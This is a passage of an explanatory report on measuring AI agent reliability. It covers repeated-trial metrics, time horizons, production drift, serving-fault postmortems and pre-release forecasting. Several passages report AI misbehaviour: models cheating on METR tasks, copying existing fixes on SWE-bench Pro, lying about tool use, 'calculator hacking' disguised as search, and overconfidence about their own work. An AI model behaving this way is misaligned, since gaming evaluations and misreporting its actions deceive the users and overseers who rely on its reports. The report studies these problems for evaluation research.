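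A critic could go further and argue that nobody needs to measure reliability separately, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always says it is certain.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it, and that researchers will keep creating harder benchmarks as agents improve. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a user. A company can send tasks to a person if its agent always fails on the same identifiable ones, but there is no obvious group to send if the agent fails on different tasks each time.

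The possible range of pass^k narrows as accuracy approaches 100%. With a mean success rate of 80%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 17% to 80%. At 99%, it must be between 92% and 99%. The critic is therefore right about very accurate agents, and a company whose agent does a fixed job may reach that accuracy even while researchers make their benchmarks harder. At the accuracy levels in the Princeton data, consistency still adds information, though less than accuracy does. Two agents on the tracker have an accuracy of about 50% and outcome consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67, so their chances of succeeding twice at the same task differ by three or four percentage points.

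### A smaller test with harsher faults

Gupta combined repetition, rewording and faults in one experiment. He gave 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping to agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and ran each combination of conditions twice. Code compared the final state of each system with the goal.

The Gemini agents succeeded in 96.9% of attempts with the original wording, failing 5 of 160. They succeeded in 88.1%, failing 19 of 160, when distracting details, corrections and paraphrases were added. GPT-4o was about as reliable but cost 82 times as much.

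Technical faults lowered the success rate more than in the Princeton test, by 7.5 percentage points for a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting and by 10 points for a more complex one that also reflects on its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the complex one from 35 of 52. Gupta's software passed error messages straight to the agent without retrying, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. A robustness score is hard to interpret without knowing which layer of the system handles retries.

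Gupta also claims that single-attempt success rates overestimate reliability by 20 to 40%. His results by type of task show a smaller gap, at most the difference between an 87.5% success rate and a pass^2 of 75%, for travel and shopping. These figures imply that a quarter of the tasks in each of these two groups succeeded once and failed once, and that none failed both times. A retry would therefore have fixed each failure, provided that the agent or user noticed it and could undo its effects. With so few tasks and only two runs, the experiment provides little evidence about reliability over longer series.

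### Longer tasks

A long task gives an agent more opportunities to make a fatal mistake. METR studies this with time horizons. It measures how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, though the agent may spend much less time on them.

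Few companies would accept a 50% success rate for unattended work, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which on this curve is h divided by 4^(1/β). When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. METR has since revised its tasks and method, so its newer figures for the same model differ.

Horizons also depend on the grader. METR's 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 11.3 hours when attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, more than 270 hours when their results were accepted as successes, and 71 hours under another way of scoring them. The range is wide because success falls slowly with task length, which means a small change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way. On a curve as flat as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, raising success on five-hour tasks from 50%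 to 60% would double the horizon. METR also has few tasks long enough to show where a very strong model's curve crosses 50%, so the grades on those tasks greatly affect the estimate.

#### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

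p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

In one model, an agent's chance of success halves with every additional h minutes a task would take a person. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps and a failure at any step ruined the whole task. Here h is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32h, the 90% horizon is 0.15h and the 99% horizon is 0.0145h. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

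Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data fairly well, but he treated it as a hypothesis that needed testing on other tasks. METR's later results fit less well. The model predicts that every agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon. METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was 10.7. Based on that agent's 50% horizon, the model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

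The evidence against the model is inconclusive because the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty hours. METR also derives both horizons from the same logistic curve, which has a different shape from Ord's.

If the higher ratios are real, these agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant risk implies, and less often on long ones. Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length would produce the same pattern. An agent might fail most attempts at some five-minute tasks yet almost always finish some five-hour ones. The tasks it fails would account for most of the early drop in the curve, and the success rate would then fall more slowly because the remaining tasks are easier for the agent. As with pass^k, averaging over tasks of different difficulty doesn't show the risk on any particular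 task.

The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. Under Ord's model, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a 99% success rate on tasks that take a person about four minutes. Under METR's logistic curve, the tasks would have to be about seven seconds long. Neither figure is a sound basis for deployment, because both extrapolate far beyond the success rates that METR's data can establish.

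### Work that carries over from one task to the next

In all the measurements so far, each task starts from a clean state. An agent that works for a company for weeks may keep notes, files and a memory of earlier cases, so one mistake can affect many later tasks. If the refund agent wrongly records that the return period is 60 days, it will mishandle every request that depends on that note until somebody corrects it.

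There is little direct evidence about agents that work for hours or days. Rabanser and colleagues say that existing benchmarks evaluate episodes lasting minutes. They list reliability over longer periods as an open research question, including how quickly errors accumulate and how far an agent's record of its work drifts from the real state of its environment. The closest case they describe is the 2023 preview of Microsoft's Bing Chat. In long conversations, the chatbot held on to false claims after users corrected it, and its persona changed. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. The case shows that reliability can fall within a single session, but because the chatbot is old, it offers little evidence of how quickly a modern agent would accumulate errors.

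An invented example shows why the rate matters. An agent succeeds on 95% of tasks when its records are correct. Each task has a 0.5% chance of adding an unnoticed error to them, after which the agent succeeds on only 70% of tasks. The chance that the records are still correct after 200 tasks is 0.995^200, or 37%. The expected success rate is then 0.37 × 95% + 0.63 × 70%, or about 79%. A benchmark that resets the agent before every task would still give 95%.

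The failures would also cluster. If a company ran many copies of this agent, each with its own records, about 63% of the copies would have an error in their records after 200 tasks and would keep failing more often than the rest. Multiplying success rates to predict success over a run of tasks would give the wrong answer, because one failure makes another more likely.

Resetting the records to a version known to be correct limits the damage. If the company in the example did this every 50 tasks, the expected success rate would never fall below about 89%. But the agent would also lose any useful information it had gathered since the last reset. Rabanser and colleagues note that researchers have not yet established what a saved state needs to contain, since an agent's plans and its understanding of a case matter as well as its data. A summary may leave out something the agent needs, while a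 full copy of its history may restore the original mistake.

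## How does production work come to differ from the test set?

Some differences between a test set and production exist from the first day, because developers choose their test tasks before they have any users. Others appear later, when users ask for different things or somebody changes the agent, the computers that run it or the systems it works with. Much of the public evidence concerns coding agents, because the companies that sell them have published usage data and accounts of their own faults.

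### The tasks people bring

SWE-bench Verified tests agents only on resolving reported issues, but people use coding agents for much else. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each session's transcript as one of nine kinds of work. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19% over the period, so a test set of bug fixes would have represented a shrinking share of the work. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%.

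The mix of users also matters. Sessions with users who seemed to be novices at the task reached at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91–92% for users of intermediate skill or better. This comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's type of occupation. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the ratings of skill and success come from the same transcript, and a user whom Claude keeps correcting looks like a novice. If the gap is real, a product that spreads from specialists to the general public will become less reliable even if the agent and the kinds of task stay the same.

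People also bring harder work as an agent improves. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic (2025) found that the average complexity score of Claude Code tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 between February and August 2025. The longest chain of actions in a session without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. In the later study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% in seven months. These estimates are coarse, but they rose within most kinds of work, including by about 43% for building something new and 32% for fixing. Even a test set that matched production in its share of each kind of work would have become too easy.

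An agent can improve while its overall success rate barely changes, because users start bringing it harder tasks. Suppose the refund company improves its agent after release, so that it succeeds on 97% of easy requests instead of 95%, and on 60% of hard ones instead of 50%. Customers notice and bring more hard requests, so the share of easy ones falls from 50% to 35%. Overall success is then 0.35 × 97% + 0.65 × 60% ≈ 73%, almost the same as the 72.5% at release.

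### Comparing test results with results in use

Few published studies compare an agent's test results with its success in production or follow one agent for months. The Claude Code data come closest. Success rates rose over seven months, but the models, users and tasks also changed, so the rise does not show how much the agent itself improved. Anthropic also judged success from transcripts and could not see whether anyone later used the code.

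Other comparisons are difficult because the figures measure different things. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, but in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic points out that the horizon measures how long tasks take humans, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

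Difficulty also seems to affect success less in real use than on tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude succeeds at 66% of tasks that require a college degree and 70% of those that require less than a high school education. On METR's tasks, the success rate falls much more from short tasks to long ones. People probably choose tasks that they expect Claude to manage, and they can correct it along the way. A success rate from such use is weak evidence of how well Claude would do on tasks they wouldn't have given it.

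### New tools, interfaces and policies

An agent may fail because its environment has changed. Website changes distorted OSWorld's results, and production agents face the same kind of change whenever a supplier redesigns a page or renames a field.

Users can also change the environment. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written for the OpenAI team that develops the coding agent Codex, reports that users were connecting more external tools to it over time. The team recommended simpler setups based on its tests, but did not publish the size of the effect. More sessions were also using compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has nearly filled its context window and continues from the summary. The team's tests confirmed that performance worsens as a session goes through more compactions. A benchmark whose tasks are too short to need compaction would not reveal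 this.

The agent's own work also becomes part of its environment. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code, reports that quality problems accumulate over iterations. A coding agent that does well on a clean project may therefore do worse on one it has been changing for months.

A policy change, such as the retailer's shorter return period, produces no error message. No one seems to have published measurements of how much such changes reduce agents' success in production.

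### Updates and serving faults

Users often reach a model through several layers of software, and a fault in any of them can make the agent worse even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic described three faults in its servers in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and three changes to Claude Code in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). The OpenAI team investigated Codex. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user named Fitch, describes a fault that the team's investigation did not find.

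| Fault or change | In effect | How it came to light | Did routine tests show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August to September 2025 | Investigation after user reports | No |
| Corrupted output from Claude | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Same investigation | No |
| Error in choosing Claude's next word | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Same investigation and further user reports | No |
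| Codex tools started with the wrong settings | October 2025 to January 2026 | One user's own tests | No |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | User complaints | Yes, but Anthropic accepted the loss |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Investigation after user complaints | No |
| Length limit on Claude Code's messages | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Broader tests after user complaints | No |

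We can't tell from the table how often routine tests work, because if a test catches a fault before release, users never encounter it and the company has no reason to publish a postmortem.

#### Faults on the servers

The first of the 2025 faults sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how requests were distributed among servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so the same model's reliability depended on where a customer had bought access to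 it.

Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third affected the step where the software picks out the most probable next words. Anthropic had used a workaround for a related problem since December 2024. Engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper bug that sometimes returned completely wrong candidates. The bug depended on details such as how many requests the server processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

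Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests did not reveal the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task could succeed despite the fault. The company relied too heavily on noisy tests, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the failed conversations. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

The Codex team at OpenAI also began its investigation because users complained. Neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. It found no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and the team stopped using it. A bug in how Codex chose words made some answers switch language mid-sentence, but Tibo said this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

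The fault that the team missed had been in Codex for a month by then. According to Fitch, programs started by Codex received different settings from those in the user's own command line, so they quietly fell back on other ways of working. This happened only in the released version and on some computers. Fitch reported it in January 2026 with benchmarks and a way to reproduce it. The account links to a fix in Codex's public code, which supports the claim that the fault existed, but the account does not establish how many users were affected.

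#### Changes to Claude Code

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, because some users had complained about long waits. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests apparently measured the loss correctly, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

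The second change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's staff did not catch the bug. Two unrelated changes also hid the problem when engineers tried to reproduce it, and the engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

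Some users routinely work in the idle sessions that Anthropic called a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison singled out this bug in his commentary (Willison, 2026), and devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks* reports that he had 11 sessions open and did more of his prompting in stale sessions than in fresh ones. A test suite that treats long breaks as rare would give this bug almost no weight, even though Willison would encounter it every day.

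The third change was an instruction to limit text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

A drop of that size is hard to see in a single run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems by three models in two harnesses. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. Even at 1.5 points, a developer would need about four complete runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop at the 5% significance level.

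An independent audit provides some evidence of Claude Code's decline. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from investigating code before changing it towards editing straight away (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account does not verify all her claims, but it describes similar symptoms. The audit is one of the few public records of an agent's behaviour in real work over time, although it covers how the agent worked more than how often it succeeded.

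Deliberate model upgrades can also cause problems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) describes a team that had to keep old models running because newer ones could break its agent's workflows. Developers fit their prompts, harness and tests to the behavior of a particular model, so a model that scores higher on benchmarks may do worse in the same product.

### Hardware limits and server load

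The computer an agent works on also affects the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory or processing power, and the most generous had no limit. Between the strictest setting and the unlimited one, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points, and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

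Giving the agent up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly changed, because the agent would have failed most of those tasks even without a crash. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so most of the gain must have come from tasks that would not have crashed. With more memory, the agent could install large software packages or run demanding tests. On one statistics task, some models first installed a standard set of packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory.

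The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems. A company should still find out what hardware a published score assumes, particularly if its own agent will run on small machines.

There is less evidence on server load. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day but did not measure the effect. They probably varied because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it.

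### Test tasks with known answers

Contamination usually means that a model saw a benchmark's tasks or solutions in training. This makes the test easier for the model than new work of the same kind, so its score can be too high even if the test set has the right mix of tasks. Adjusting the score for a new task mix, as the next part describes, does not correct for contamination.

Agents can also find the answers during the test. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, had an agent audit attempts at SWE-bench Pro, whose problems come from real software projects. Cursor reports that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked the projects' later history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

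A vendor made these measurements, and some of the fall in scores may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, which implies that it could still solve most of the problems for which it had looked up the answer. Composer 2.5's score fell further, so the gap between the two models widened from 12 points to 19.

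Copying may also help explain how agents pass the faulty tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. If a test requires a detail that the task description omits, an agent that copies the original fix will include it. An agent can't do this with a company's new bugs, because no fix exists yet.

### Reliability behind restrictions

The study by Pan and colleagues suggests that companies manage to use agents in production despite these differences largely by limiting what the agents can do and having people check the results. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. Their main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or a pilot. The percentages are a rough guide to practice in 2025, because the researchers recruited many participants through their own networks and events, and not everyone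 answered every question.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent. They compared versions on live users, collected feedback and monitored the agent in production. The other five built their own test sets, which took months in regulated fields with no public data. Of the 31 survey respondents who said how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a judge also had people review its verdicts or the agent's work. Some teams had no quick way of knowing whether a task had succeeded. One team whose AI agent handled insurance tasks learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

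Most of the agents had little freedom. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent could investigate faults in a computer system and write a report but could not change it. Others worked in an isolated copy of the system until their changes had passed automatic checks.

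Data from Anthropic's customers suggest the same. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard and 73% from agents with a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. A model made these estimates from limited context and could not always distinguish real actions from tests.

The reliability that users see therefore depends on the agent's restrictions and human checks as well as on the agent itself. Suppose a person reviews every decision by the refund agent, which is right 72.5% of the time at release. If the reviewer catches and corrects 90% of the mistakes without spoiling any good decisions, only 2.75% of customers get a wrong result. If the company then removes the reviewer because the success rate is 97%, the failure rate will rise tenfold, to 27.5%.

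The company can avoid this mistake by recording what the agent decided before the reviewer changed it. But the record can't include actions that the agent was never allowed to take. If the agent could only recommend refunds, giving it access to the payment system creates new ways to fail, such as paying the wrong account or paying the same customer twice, and the production record has no data on these failures.

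Supervision may also loosen without a formal decision. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had not stopped paying attention. But an interruption can come after the agent has acted, which is a more serious problem if it was making a payment than if it was writing a draft.

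## Can reliability in production be estimated before release?

Before release, a company knows how its agent did on test tasks, and it often has records of real requests that its staff or an earlier agent handled. Several methods combine this information to estimate how the new agent will do in production, and each relies on something staying the same between the test and real use.

### Reweighting test results

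If a test set has the wrong mix of tasks, the company can correct for this by giving some results more weight than others. The weight of a task type is its share of production work divided by its share of the test set, and the estimate is the weighted average of the results:

p̂ = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = production share of task i's type / test share of task i's type

Here n is the number of test tasks, and yᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task i and 0 if it failed. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

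Suppose the refund company tested its agent on 320 easy and 80 hard requests. The agent succeeded at 304 of the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones, or 86% overall. Half the requests in production are easy, so each easy result gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each hard result a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated success rate in production is (304 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5)/400 = 72.5%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Its 95% confidence interval is ±5.6 points, compared with ±3.4 for the unweighted 86%. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 400²/625 = 256. The 400 weighted results therefore give about as precise an estimate as 256 tasks drawn at random from the production mix. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 80 hard tasks. Adding 100 easy tasks would leave the margin at 5.6 points, while adding 100 hard ones would cut it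 to 3.8.

The margin covers only sampling error. Reweighting also assumes that the agent's success rate within each type is the same in production as on the test. If the agent saw some of the hard test tasks in training, or if the hard requests in production are harder than those on the test, the estimate will be too high.

It also assumes that the test set includes every kind of request. Suppose 10% of production requests are refunds in a foreign currency, which the company never tested, and the rest are half easy and half hard. The agent might fail at all of these refunds or succeed at all of them, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 0.9 × 72.5% = 65.3% to 75.3%, before sampling error. More tests of familiar requests won't narrow this range, but tests of foreign-currency refunds will. The company could also narrow it by assuming that the agent does no better on these refunds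 than on hard requests, which lowers the upper limit to 70.3%.

Researchers have tried to replace hand-made task types with weights for individual requests. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses neural networks to learn how common different prompts are in two coding benchmarks, then reweights a model's results on one to predict its score on the other. The method assumes that a given model's performance on a given metric depends only on the mix of prompts. This is reasonable for short coding problems, but an agent's success also depends on its tools, the company's policies and the computer it works on.

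Companies that often change their agents may also want to run fewer tests each time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) used 574 past test runs of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Running 200 adaptively chosen questions, 38.5% of the full set, was enough to estimate the full score with an average error of about one point. But this was an estimate of the benchmark score, so a company would still have to correct for any difference between the mix of tasks in the benchmark and in production.

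### Estimating success without new labels

A company may be able to run its agent on a sample of real requests but unable to afford expert checks of the results. Several methods are meant to estimate the success rate anyway.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called average thresholded confidence. The method sets a confidence threshold on the labelled test set so that the share of answers above it equals the share that are correct. The refund agent succeeded at 344 of 400 test tasks, so the threshold would go just below its 344th highest confidence score. If 74% of production requests score above the threshold, the estimated success rate is 74%.

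The method's reported average errors on image and text classifiers were between 0.4 and 5.8 points for most kinds of shift. The errors were larger when the images showed new subgroups of familiar categories, such as kinds of animal that were missing from the training data. For one type of network, the average error on these images was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the data set.

The method works less well when confidence is a poor predictor of success, which is a problem with agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to review patches for 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and estimate the chance that each patch was correct. Each model reviewed patches written by an agent based on that same model.

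| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Chance of rating a good patch above a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Faulty tests probably explain some of the gap between the estimates and the results, since OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to be broken. But even if the tests for every broken task had rejected a correct patch, the success rates would be only about 65%, 52% and 57%.

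Overconfidence alone would not affect Garg's method, because the threshold adjusts for it. The scores in the last column are the more serious problem, since guessing would score 0.5. If the refund agent's confidence were unrelated to difficulty, the same share of requests would exceed the threshold in production as on the test, and the method would estimate 86% whatever the production mix. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate, these scores rose to 0.57 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, but with 100 tasks the gains were not statistically significant.

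A developer can train a separate model to predict an agent's success from past attempts. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports that such predictors learn which kinds of question are easy and fail when the mix of questions changes. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) finds that confidence estimates can also become much worse after an agent is trained further with reinforcement learning.

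*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (YanZe Cao, 2026) tests how well a predictor works for agents it was not trained on, using ten agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified. The errors were similar for most agents, with two exceptions. When the predictor was confident that GPT-5 mini would succeed, the agent succeeded about 14 points less often than predicted. When it was confident that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail, the error was about 11 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a predictor that works for the current agent will work for the next one.

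#### Agreement between models

Other methods measure how often different models give the same answer. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found a pattern among neural networks that classify data. For many kinds of shift, the networks' accuracy on new data is close to a straight-line function of their accuracy on the old data, after a standard transformation. The agreement between pairs of networks follows the same line. Since nobody needs labels to measure agreement, one can fit the line from agreement alone:

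Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on old data) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The same equation estimates a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, an accuracy of 86% on the old data gives an estimate of 72% on the new data.

The pattern fails for one set of medical images from different laboratories, and the paper does not claim that it is universal. Agreement doesn't follow a line for those images either, so the user can tell not to rely on the estimate. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) shows that the method can work for language models given additional training on a task, if their mistakes differ enough. Copies that differed only in the order of their training data agreed too often on new data, so the method would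 overestimate their accuracy.

Large language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Before attempting each task, Kaddour's three models predicted whether they would succeed. They agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

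Comparing repeated runs of one agent isn't enough to estimate its reliability in production. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) points out that many deployed agents are nearly deterministic, so repeated runs will agree even when they are wrong.

#### Why no method works for every change

These estimates can't detect a change in what counts as success, such as the retailer's shorter return period. The requests, the agent's answers and its confidence may all stay the same while the true success rate falls.

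Garg and colleagues prove more generally that labelled test data and unlabelled production data cannot determine a model's accuracy in production without an assumption that fixes how the right answers relate to the inputs there. Different assumptions can give different estimates from the same data.

In another invented example, an agent pays every claim that has a receipt and refuses the rest. In testing, 80% of claims have a receipt. Of these, 90% are genuine, while 60% of the claims without a receipt are fraudulent, so the agent is right 84% of the time. In production, only 65% of claims have a receipt. If claims with and without receipts are each as likely to be genuine as before, the agent is now right 79.5% of the time. If instead fraud has risen from 20% of claims to 50%, and honest and dishonest customers each supply receipts as often as before, the agent is right only 75% of the time.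 The share of claims with receipts is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell which estimate is correct without checking some of the claims for fraud.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer can also run a new model on real past requests and grade what it does. OpenAI published its version of this, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The team picks messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and has the candidate model write the next reply. A grader model checks the reply for unwanted behaviours. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of how common it will be after release. Once the new model is in use, the team runs the same grader on its real replies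 and compares the two rates.

They simulated GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using the versions that reason before answering. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding business customers, conversations with file attachments and Codex. The 20 behaviours included hateful content, help with violent crime, invented facts and lies about tool use.

The forecasts therefore cover misbehaviour, not how often the model did what the user wanted. One of the behaviours is falsely claiming to have finished a task, but a model that fails and reports the failure would not count. The behaviours are also rare. In GPT-5.4, their rates ranged from about 2 to 322 cases per 100,000 replies.

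#### How accurate the forecasts were

The results for GPT-5.4 varied widely. These are some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
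| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Its actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the models. The paper's figures for GPT-5.4 alone give the same median, but they also give a median of about 1.5 for a forecast that simply assumes every behaviour will stay as common as it was in GPT-5.2.

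In the formal test, which used a measure the team had chosen in advance, simulation did better than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average (p = 0.66). The paper emphasises behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, where simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. However, a no-change forecast is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 for these behaviours, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

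Simulation was better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common than OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases, which is the source of OpenAI's 92% figure, and the usual test was right in 7. Only four of the 13 cases were from GPT-5.4, and the team made its predictions for the earlier models in retrospect. With smaller changes included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

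The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The paper's main results use the April forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected mistakes in the figures for both comparison methods, so it does not treat the April forecasts' advantage over the usual test (p = 0.047) as confirmed. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either method.

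To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the requests were the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. That difference explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software for running the model that differed from the production software, which they say they have since fixed.

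The comparison can't reveal mistakes that the grader makes in both settings. If the grader misses half of all invented facts both before and after release, the forecast may look accurate even though the true rate of invented facts is twice as high.

#### Simulating tools for coding agents

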